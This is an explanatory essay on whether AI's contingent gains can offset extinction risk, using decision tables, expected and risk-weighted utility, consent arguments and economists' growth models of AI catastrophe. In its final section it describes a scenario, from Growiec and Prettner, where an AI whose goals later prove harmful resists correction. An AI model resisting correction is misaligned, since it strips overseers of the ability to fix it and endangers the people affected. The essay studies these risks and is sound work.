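# Why gains from AI that exist only if catastrophe is avoided may not offset extinction risk

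## What does it mean to say that the gains and the catastrophe fall in different worlds?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to speed up economic growth, cure diseases and perhaps slow or reverse ageing. Many researchers think that the same technology could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people, and some heads of those companies reportedly agree. The gains arrive only if the catastrophe does not happen, so anyone who dies in the catastrophe never receives them. This is the basis of one objection to weighing the gains against the risk, as public argument about AI often does. People disagree about how much it matters to whether building such systems now is a sensible gamble, and to whether a company may expose the public to the danger as long as it shares the proceeds.

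Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, made this objection to the podcaster Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. "The downsides can undermine a world that can sustain the upsides," he said. AI may help to find cancer drugs, but the drugs would not stop a pathogen designed to wipe out humanity, which would leave nobody to treat. Tristan Harris argued similarly that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 per cent but also yield cyberweapons that can bring down the financial system on which money and growth depend. A month earlier, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he had used the cancer example with a rogue AI in place of the pathogen.

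Harris combines two claims here. The first is that the good things AI brings do not prevent the bad ones. This causal claim may be false in particular cases, since an AI that designs vaccines quickly might well reduce the harm from a pathogen. The second is that a bad enough event would leave no one able to enjoy the good things. The objection depends only on the second claim, which is strongest for extinction. By contrast, a cyberattack on the banks would leave people poorer and frightened but still able to take a cancer drug.

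Later in the same interview, Harris went further and concluded that "you do not get those upsides". Taken literally, that is true only if catastrophe is certain. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, people have a nine-in-ten chance of getting the upsides, and the question is how to judge a prospect that includes both possibilities.

### The running example

Decision theorists set out such choices in a table. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean. The rows of her table are the possible actions, which are living on a boat and staying in the home town. The columns are states of the world, meaning conditions that the person cannot control but that matter for the choice, such as whether the boat is seaworthy. Each cell holds the outcome of an action in a given state. The year of sailing is worth 200 if the boat is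 seaworthy and 20 if it isn't. Staying at home is worth 100 in both states, because the boat's condition doesn't affect that outcome.

The choice about AI has the same structure. The state of the world is whether AI built now would prove safe or catastrophic. Nobody can choose which is true when deciding whether to build it, and one of them is true whether or not anyone does. The table below gives the value of the rest of one person's life, on a scale where 0 means no remaining life and 100 means the life that person would have without the AI.

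| | AI built now would prove safe (probability 90%) | AI built now would prove catastrophic (probability 10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 150 | 0 | 135 |
| Do not build | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The top left cell is the success world, where people build the AI and no catastrophe follows. The top right cell is the catastrophe world. The whole bottom row is the baseline, which is how people fare if nobody builds the AI, or nobody builds it yet. The success world is 50 points above the baseline. Those points are a contingent gain, a benefit that people receive only in the success world. The probability of catastrophe is p, here 10 per cent.

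The bottom right cell is the easiest to overlook. It covers the case where the AI would have been catastrophic and nobody builds it. The person in the table lives an ordinary life worth 100, with the usual illnesses and accidents already allowed for, and never finds out what building the AI would have done. In this case, building it would take away all 100 points the person had left. It would be a mistake to measure that loss as the 50-point dividend or as a fall from 150, because 150 was never possible in that column.

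The comparison depends on the baseline, which depends on who is choosing. The table fits a decision by people who can keep the AI from coming into existence, such as governments acting together. A single company may see its position differently. Harris described developers who believe that somebody will build the dangerous system regardless, which gives them what he called "an ethical off-ramp". On that belief, the bottom right cell is close to 0 instead of 100, because a rival would build the same system a few months later and holding back would save nobody. Whether the belief is correct is a factual question about rivals and treaties, but anyone who fills in the bottom row with 100 has assumed that restraint works.

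The bottom row may also be too pessimistic. Harris compared the choice to the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child who waits gets two sweets instead of one. People who deal with the dangers first would likewise get the benefits afterwards. The running example leaves out this third option, waiting to make the technology safer, which would have its own outcomes and perhaps a value well above 100.

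### What the numbers mean

The last column gives expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The expected value of building is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 0 = 135. The expected value of not building is 100, because the outcome is 100 in either state. Building's 35-point advantage can also be calculated from its gains and losses relative to not building, since a 90 per cent chance of gaining 50 adds 45 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 subtracts 10. The advantage disappears when p reaches one third, because two thirds of 150 is 100. One third is therefore the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the gain still makes the gamble worth taking on a stated theory. The theory here is that people should choose the option with the highest expected value.

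The best choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If staying dry with the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0 and walking dry without the umbrella scores 10, taking it has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. If the scores are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The same is true of the AI table. Everyone might agree that the success world is better than the baseline and that the baseline is better than death. But if the success world were worth 105 instead of 150, building would have an expected value of 94.5, and the advice would flip.

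The example therefore assumes that the success world is half as far above the baseline as death is below it. Adding the same amount to every figure, or doubling them all, would not change the comparison. But the figures must be finite, because an average of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined. On The Great Simplification, Harris described AI as "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk". This may capture how the subject strikes people, but it can't be used to compare the rows.

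Two columns are also a drastic simplification. An AI might do moderate harm, for example, or enrich some countries and ruin others. Thoma reports the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "grand world" problems, which list every circumstance that might matter to the person choosing, and the coarser "small world" problems that people can actually solve. She also reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that using the coarse version is rational to the extent that a person has good reason to think the full version would give the same answer. Nobody could claim to have such good reason in the case of a four-cell table about AI. The table serves only to separate things that people ordinarily lump together when they talk about harms and benefits.

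The running example leaves out inequality on purpose. It gives every person the same 150 in the success world and the same 0 in the catastrophe world, so it describes a common-fate risk, under which everyone comes to harm or everyone escapes it. If the gains still fail in some sense to offset the danger when everyone shares them equally, unfair sharing cannot be the reason. Hagens told Harris that the gains would go to a tiny fraction of humanity while everybody else bore the risk, and Harris agreed. That may well be so, but it is a separate complaint about who gets what within the success world.

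### Before and after

A person can judge the "Build" row ex ante or ex post. Judging it ex ante means looking at people's prospects before anyone knows which state is the true one, when each person's prospect has an expected value of 135. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare once the true state is known, when each person has either 150 or 0.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral complaints should be judged by people's prospects or by outcomes. The question is still debated among contractualists, who hold, roughly, that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes problems with both approaches. Judging by prospects gives moral weight to seemingly irrelevant information about people's identities and leads to objectionable rules. Judging by outcomes gives counterintuitive results when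 a society imposes risks on its members.

The choice of standpoint affects what counts as compensation. Compensation is a payment that leaves a harmed person no worse off than at the baseline. A firm whose lorry wrecks a parked car can pay for the repair because the owner is still alive and can use the money. Compensating someone in the catastrophe world would mean raising them from 0 back to the baseline of 100. The same person is 50 points above the baseline in the safe world, but those points can't be transferred to the catastrophe world because only one of the two worlds will occur.

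### Four things "cannot offset" might mean

People who say that the gains from AI cannot offset the risk of extinction may be making any of four claims. In these claims, the "dividend" is the gain that exists only if catastrophe is avoided, viewed as something to distribute.

1. Nobody in the catastrophe world receives the dividend.
2. The dividend does not compensate the people who die.
3. The dividend cannot make the gamble worth taking.
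4. The dividend cannot make it permissible to impose the gamble on other people.

If catastrophe means that everyone dies, then by definition nobody in the catastrophe world receives the dividend, which exists only in the success world. (Survivors who have lost all say over their future are a different case, as are people who enjoy some of the gains before the catastrophe.) But because this is true by definition, it cannot support much of a conclusion by itself. It would be true even if the probability of catastrophe, p, were one in a billion, and it is true of every fatal risk that people take for the sake of a later pleasure. A driver who dies on the way to a concert does not hear the music, but few people think this shows that nobody should drive to concerts.

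Saying that the dead go uncompensated also assumes that compensation depends on how people fare ex post. That is a natural use of the word, but someone could object that each person traded a certain 100 for a prospect worth 135, and so was no worse off at the time of the trade, which is the time that counts. Rejecting this objection requires a reason to think that compensation must reach people in the outcome where they are harmed.

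Who receives the gains does not settle whether the gamble is worth taking. In the running example's table, nobody in the catastrophe world receives any of the gain, yet building still has the higher expected value. Anyone who thinks the gamble is a bad one must either dispute the figures, by arguing for a higher p or a smaller gain, or reject averaging across the two worlds. The claim that the gains "cannot" offset the risk is stronger than a judgment about one set of figures, because it means that no dividend would ever be large enough, however small the risk.

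Whether people may impose the gamble on others is a different question from whether the gamble is a good one, and an anecdote of Harris's shows how easily the two are confused. In a November 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Harris retold a remark that he attributed to a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. The co-founder had said that, given a 20 per cent chance that everybody dies and an 80 per cent chance of utopia, he would "clearly accelerate". Harris replied that six people may not make that decision for eight billion who never consented to it. Harris did not name the co-founder, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence of what developers think.

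The co-founder was talking about whether the bet is a good one, and Harris about who may make it, so both could be right. With p at 20 per cent, the "Build" row of the running example is worth 120, which is still more than 100. A person could accept that calculation and yet deny that anyone may place the bet for a stranger, much as a surgeon may not perform a beneficial operation on a patient who has refused it. Conversely, adults who all agree to a foolish bet do not wrong anyone by making it.

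A developer might try to meet Harris's complaint by promising the public a share of the gains. Such an offer relies on benefit-conditioned permission, the principle that one may expose others to a risk if they receive a sufficient share of the gains. A larger share increases what people get in the success world, but they still get 0 in the catastrophe world. Whether that defeats the principle depends on what a share of the gains is supposed to do for people who never agreed to the risk.

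## Does expected-value reasoning hide the split?

In the running example, building has an expected value of 135 and not building has 100. People who still hold that no dividend could make the gamble worth taking may suspect that the average hides the catastrophe. The average combines a world where everyone is 50 points better off with one where everyone is dead, and the result looks like an improvement for everybody.

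But the expected value includes the catastrophe. If the AI were certain to be safe, building it would be worth 150, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers that value by 15 points. Ten of those points reflect the possible loss of ordinary life, which is worth 100, and the other five reflect the possible loss of the 50-point dividend. A correct average therefore allows for the fact that the gains arrive only if things go well. It can also count against building, as it does here once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third.

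In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose an average of nearly five months (1 per cent of 40 years) to save five minutes. That expected loss is reason enough to refuse, without a special rule about deaths. Häggström also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for one product. He hesitates to base a prohibition on this figure because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If averaging errs here, it may be by giving remote catastrophes too much weight.

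Every gamble wins in some states and loses in others. A bet on heads loses when the coin lands tails, fire insurance leaves a householder worse off in every year without a fire, and a patient who dies under the anaesthetic gets none of the years the operation might have added. If gains in one state could never offset losses in another, nobody could reasonably bet, insure a house or have a life-saving operation. Applied evenly, this rule would also forbid doing nothing, since not building the AI leaves everyone 50 points worse off in the state where it would have been safe. A defender could apply the rule only to departures from the baseline, allowing them only if people end up no worse off in any state, but that version would still forbid the operation, however small the risk.

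Häggström doesn't want a rule like that either. He would accept a manoeuvre with a fatality risk of 1 in 10³⁰, which he thinks is smaller than the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe. So the cutoff for acceptable risk must be above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this cutoff a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2 per cent per release, the chance of surviving them all falls below one half after 35 releases. The p in the running example must therefore cover the whole course of action being decided on.

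### Surgery and Russian roulette

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient in his example has advanced heart disease and can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. A bypass operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years in better health.

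Both gambles have the split, since the roulette player and the patient each collect only if they live. They differ in the baseline and the size of the gain. Suppose a healthy person, whose ordinary life is worth 100, plays Russian roulette with one round in a six-chambered revolver, for a prize that would raise that value to 102. The expected value of playing is five sixths of 102, or 85, which is less than the 100 from not playing. Now suppose the heart patient's remaining life is worth 5 without the operation and 80 if it succeeds. The operation is then worth having at any risk of death below about 94 per cent. When death counts as 0, the break-even risk is one minus the ratio of the baseline to the value of success, which is about 2 per cent for the roulette player and one third for the running example.

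Bostrom defends the surgery comparison by arguing that everyone now alive will die anyway without some radical advance in medicine, a point he develops in a model of life expectancy. The comparison fits some people better than others. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch, and that waiting is less risky for the young and healthy. A healthy twenty-year-old is more like a patient whose condition will kill them in sixty years, and who might well put off a dangerous operation while surgeons improve their technique. Bostrom lists the prospect of a better surgeon among the things that should affect the decision.

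The heart patient can also refuse the risk and go home in the same condition as before. When a company builds a dangerous AI, nobody can refuse the risk while their neighbours accept it. Häggström notes that this makes informed consent hard to carry over from medicine. If every person had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. He reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto for everyone should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and he criticises Bostrom for writing "not a word about consent".

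A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. The reply is fair about the odds, but calculating the public's interests doesn't establish that the public agrees to the operation.

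The patient also decides what the outcomes are worth. Bostrom's figures measure how long people live and how good their lives are. In the GreaterWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, commenters credited Jan Kulveit with pointing out that people want other things too, such as for their children to grow up or for humanity to continue. A heart operation doesn't also risk the lives of the patient's children. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, people value success much less than Bostrom assumes, or consider catastrophe much worse.

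Another commenter argued that AI could produce outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. The running example can represent such outcomes with a negative value. If the catastrophe world were worth −100 instead of 0, building would still be worth 125 when p is 10 per cent, but the cutoff would fall from one third to 20 per cent.

Finally, a surgeon can usually quote a death rate from earlier operations, but Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Russell made a related complaint in September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Manufacturers of aeroplanes and medicines must meet safety requirements before they expose anyone to their products, and he wants AI developers to do the same.

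### Money that only survivors receive

People buy payments that stop at death to fund their retirement, though a critic who accepts the argument so far might still think something is wrong with such payments. With the simplest annuity, a person hands over savings in return for an income until death, and the heirs get nothing.

Suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of dying this year, has no heirs and cannot use money when dead. An insurer offers them either 90 whether they live or die, paid to their estate if they die, or 100 only if they survive. Both offers have the same expected cost to the insurer, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. The person should take the 100, because it gives them 10 more if they live and neither sum is any use to them if they die. With the first offer, a tenth of the expected payout would go to the estate and be wasted.

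This is a one-year version of a result from the economist Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which showed that people who meet certain strict assumptions should put all their savings into annuities. They maximise expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are for them. They are uncertain only about when they will die, don't care about leaving money to anyone, and can buy annuities at a fair price, with no margin for the insurer. *Annuities and Individual Welfare* (Davidoff, Brown and Diamond, 2003) lists these assumptions and proves that much weaker ones are enough. The result still holds if people can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome, don't want to leave bequests, and can buy annuities that pay survivors more than comparable investments after costs. They need not obey the axioms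 of expected utility. The 100 is better in one state and no worse in the other, so even someone who distrusts averages has reason to prefer it.

The condition about heirs is usually what makes the result unrealistic, since parents often want to leave some money to their children. Extinction would leave no children to receive it, so a developer who promised to pay only if catastrophe was avoided would not be withholding anything people could use if it happened.

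In Yaari's result, annuity buyers face the same chance of dying whichever contract they choose, so they only have to decide when the money should arrive. A developer's dividend, however, comes with an added risk of death. Yaari's result shows that paying only survivors is a sensible way to deliver a given sum, but not whether any sum is large enough to justify that risk.

### How the catastrophe drops out of sight

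People can still hide the split with numbers, and three habits do so.

The simplest way to hide the split is to quote the benefit on the assumption of success. In the running example, someone could truthfully say that AI would make people 50 points better off if it went well, and the listener may forget the condition. The 50 stays the same as the danger p grows from 1 per cent to 40 per cent, although at 40 per cent the gamble is worth less than the baseline. Bostrom writes that there is "tremendous upside" if the transition goes well, and then weighs that upside against the risk. Readers of public argument about AI may have to do the weighing themselves. Häggström describes two essays by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he covers what could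 go wrong. Writing about each subject separately is not dishonest, but anyone who reads only the first essay has a description of the success world without its probability.

A more serious mistake is to average money instead of wellbeing. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise multiply world output by ten. Expected output is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 times today's level, so the project doubles it. But if ten times the income would raise the value of a person's life from 100 to 150, the expected value of that life with the project is only 0.2 × 150 = 30, compared with 100 without it. Life after success would have to be worth 500 for the project to break even.

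The two calculations differ because extra money usually matters less to people the more they have. On economists' standard account, described in *What is risk aversion*, a person who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing values the second $50 less than the first. If wellbeing has a ceiling below 500, no income, however large, would make the 80 per cent gamble worthwhile. Output is also a poor measure of the loss, because it would be zero both after extinction and during a general strike in which everybody stopped work but stayed alive. Expected utility theory avoids this error because it averages how good the outcomes are for people.

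A correct average can still mislead when it is the only figure people see. A policy that guarantees everyone a life worth 135 has the same mean as the running example, which gives them 150 or 0, and as a project with a 10 per cent chance of 1,350 and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A minister who hears only the mean cannot tell whether anybody might die. An honest report would also give the outcomes and their probabilities.

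A believer in expected utility can agree that the minister should see the full list and still think it makes no difference to the choice. The numbers are supposed to measure how much each outcome matters, including how bad it is to die. If they do, a certain 135 is exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of 150, though many people would disagree.

### Is the average enough?

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. They might refuse even if offered an additional $10,000 or year of life. He explains this in the standard way, by supposing that later years add less value than earlier ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak allows another explanation, on which someone may value every year equally and still refuse because they care about how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The figures in the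 running example, including the 150, already measure the value of a life, so they account for diminishing returns. A person who accepts them but still prefers the certain 135 therefore needs a reason of Buchak's kind.

The case against such reasons rests on the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made part of his theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect which option a person prefers. A problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais tests this. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Ahmed presents the problem as a lottery with 100 tickets. With the customary prizes, the options are as follows.

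| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Ahmed reports that most people prefer A to B but also D to C, a combination that the sure-thing principle rules out. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the first 11 tickets should matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Savage's defenders can say that most people are making a mistake, and Ahmed concedes that what most people prefer may prove nothing about what is rational.

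Averaging depends on this principle. The running example added 45 points for the safe state and subtracted 10 for the catastrophic one, as if each could be assessed separately. Buchak thinks a rational person may consider them together. People who choose A over B may reasonably care that A guarantees them a million dollars, and whether it does depends on all the tickets together.

Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. The general formula appears in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's book. It starts with the worst outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility theory multiplies an improvement by q, the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak multiplies it by r(q), where r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. For two outcomes the rule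 is:

value = worst + r(q) × (best − worst)

If r(q) is simply q, this gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q² instead. They would still believe the chance of success is 90 per cent, but would weight the improvement by only 0.9² = 0.81. Building would then be worth 0 + 0.81 × 150 = 121.5, while a guaranteed 135 would still be worth 135. The same function permits the common answers to Allais's problem. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, A scores 1 against 0.9901 for B, and D scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for C.

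| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Risk-weighted value, r(q) = q² | Value of not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 121.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 120 | 96 | 100 |
| 30% | 105 | 73.5 | 100 |
| 40% | 90 | 54 | 100 |

The risk-weighted cutoff is the extinction risk p at which (1 − p)² × 150 = 100. The chance of success must be the square root of two thirds, about 81.6 per cent, so the cutoff is 18.4 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent under expected-value reasoning. The unnamed co-founder in Tristan Harris's story would accept a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying. Given the same beliefs and values, that bet is good under expected-value reasoning but bad under risk weighting.

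The square is only an illustration. Cubing the probability would lower the cutoff to 12.6 per cent. Buchak's theory does not single out one function as correct for everybody, which is awkward when millions of people with different attitudes to risk face the same gamble. The theory also does not support the claim that no dividend could ever be large enough. With squared weights and an 80 per cent chance of extinction, the success world would have to be worth more than 2,500 instead of more than 500, a much higher threshold but still a finite one. To reject the gamble however large the dividend, a person would have to give no weight to any improvement short of certainty, which would also rule out everyday risks such as crossing a street.

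The main reply to Buchak is that people who reject the sure-thing principle can end up paying fees that gain them nothing. Suppose someone with squared weights holds option B. They prefer A, so they pay a small fee to swap. The organiser then announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is, A pays a guaranteed million, while B offers ten chances in eleven of five million. B now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for A, so the person pays again to swap back. If the ticket is one of the other 89, A and B pay the same and the first fee was wasted. Either way, the person ends up with what B would have paid, minus the fees.

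A defender of Buchak can answer that someone who foresees the second swap may refuse the first, or may make a plan and stick to it. That is reasonable advice, but it is still odd that the person in the lottery turns down B today while knowing that tomorrow's news will make them either prefer B or be indifferent. A government with the same attitude to risk could in principle reject an AI project before its safety tests, even though it would be content to approve the project afterwards whatever the results.

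Some defenders of expected utility accommodate the dislike of risk by counting it as part of the outcomes. A survivor who has been through a 10 per cent chance of extinction might value that life at 135 instead of 150, and 0.9 × 135 gives Buchak's figure of 121.5. This keeps the sure-thing principle, but the value of the success world then depends on how much danger people went through to reach it. With p at 20 per cent, that value would have to be 120.

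## How much extinction risk could higher incomes justify?

The running example assumes that success would raise the value of a person's life from 100 to 150. Much of what people expect from AI is faster economic growth, so defending a figure like 150 requires estimating how much higher incomes improve a life. Economists have a standard method for this, and most versions of it imply a limit on the risk that higher incomes alone can justify. That limit depends on two numbers that nobody knows precisely.

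With death at 0, building the AI and not building it are equally good when (1 − p) × S = B, where B is the value of the baseline and S the value of the success world. The risk cutoff is therefore:

cutoff = 1 − B/S

The highest justifiable risk depends only on the ratio of the success world's value, S, to the baseline's. A success world worth twice the baseline would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent, and one worth ten times the baseline would justify up to 90 per cent. If S could rise without limit, a large enough gain would justify any risk short of certain death. If S has a ceiling, the justifiable risk is capped at some level below 100 per cent, however much incomes rise.

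### Why extra income does less and less good

Extra money does people less good the richer they are, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A curvature parameter, γ (gamma), measures how quickly the benefit shrinks. When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

When γ = 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so this case is called log utility. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing rises slowly but has no upper limit. When γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. The sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never exceeds one, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people get. Wellbeing has a ceiling for every γ above 1, and economists call this bounded utility.

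To put this into the cutoff formula, set present consumption at 1 and let V be the value of a year of present life, measured in years of present consumption. If consumption rises permanently to c, a year of life is worth:

V + ln(c), if γ = 1

V + (1 − c^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), if γ is above 1

The second expression never exceeds V + 1/(γ − 1), even if consumption is infinite.

The economist Charles Jones puts V at about 6 in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If people pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

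With V at 6, the cutoffs for a permanent rise in consumption are as follows.

| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Thousandfold | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

If consumption rises tenfold and γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 + (1 − 1/10) = 6.9, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0 per cent. Raising consumption from ten times its present level to a thousand times adds little more than one percentage point to the cutoff, and no increase in consumption can take it above one seventh.

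The table is an illustration, not Jones's growth model. It assumes that consumption jumps at once and would never rise without AI. Even so, it shows how optimistic the running example is if AI only raises incomes. On the example's scale, where present life is worth 100, life with unlimited wealth would be worth 117 at γ = 2 and 108 at γ = 3. Under log utility, it could reach 150, but only with 20 times present consumption.

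### Jones's growth models

Jones published the final version of his paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The figures here come from the working paper, which contains two models.

In the simpler one, a society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Consumption grows by 10 per cent for every year the AI runs, and every year carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a number that Jones says he made up. People can stop at any point and keep what they have gained. Another year is worth the danger as long as:

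yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

At the start, the left side is 1% × 6, or 6 per cent. This is less than 10 per cent, so the society should run the AI. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When it is worth ten, the left side reaches 10 per cent and the society should stop.

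Under log utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the society has run a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of 4 per cent. At γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have run a risk of 2 per cent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, even under log utility, because 2% × 6 is more than 10 per cent.

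The one-in-three figure is the risk people would choose to run if they could stop whenever they liked. If they had to choose between the whole 55-fold rise and none of it, they would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, because life after success would be worth 10, compared with 6 today.

Jones's second model is closer to the running example, because the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, which is how Jones represents a technological singularity. He discounts future wellbeing by 2 per cent a year, after allowing for births and deaths. If AI has no effect on death rates, the cutoffs are:

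| | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, the 7.1 per cent cutoff for infinite consumption is half the 14.3 per cent in the earlier table because the baseline here includes growth of 2 per cent a year. That growth doubles consumption every 35 years, so people who turn down the AI still get much of the benefit of being rich, but later and without risking extinction from AI.

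Infinite consumption is also not much better than fast growth. "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates," Jones said of 10 per cent growth in Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), and he considered that as good as a singularity. In his figures, the gap is modest at γ = 2 and smaller at γ = 3. But with log utility (γ = 1), the gap is enormous. A planner with γ at or below 1 would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature focuses on values above 1.

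In slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones summarises the published paper and gives a cutoff of 33 per cent under log utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The 2 per cent figure is below the working paper's 4 to 5 per cent for γ = 2. Jones also suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which would help explain why some of them are keener on the gamble than the public.

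### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Jones's second model has a single moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow the catastrophe to come later, after people have enjoyed some of the gains. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.) They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their account, growth can explode only if people hand their important decisions over to the AI, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They call this handover an AI takeover, even when it goes well.

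AI can go badly in two main ways. Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, in which case everyone dies immediately. Or its goals may suit people at first but prove harmful later, when the AI resists correction. For example, it might keep expanding an industry whose pollution becomes lethal only after decades.

In the baseline case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent.

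| Danger after the takeover | When the planner would develop the AI |
|---|---|
| Extinction is certain, at a known date | Only if it is at least 196 years away |
| One immediate risk of extinction | Only if the risk is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% immediate risk, and a possible extinction after 50 years | Only if the chance of the later extinction is below about 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising as people get richer | Never |

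The risk the planner will accept depends heavily on γ. Under log utility (γ = 1), the cutoff for an immediate risk is 45 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. At γ = 2, the cutoff is about 1 in 87,000, or 0.001 per cent. An immediate risk of 0.003 per cent already exceeds that, so when Growiec and Prettner combine it with a possible later extinction, the planner refuses at every combination of growth and discount rates they try.

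These refusals are less absolute than they sound. When the risk rises with consumption, "never" means that the planner would agree only if the link between consumption and risk were too weak for the calculation to distinguish from zero. Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which the yearly risk levels off, and there the baseline planner accepts a long-run risk of up to about 0.009 per cent a year.

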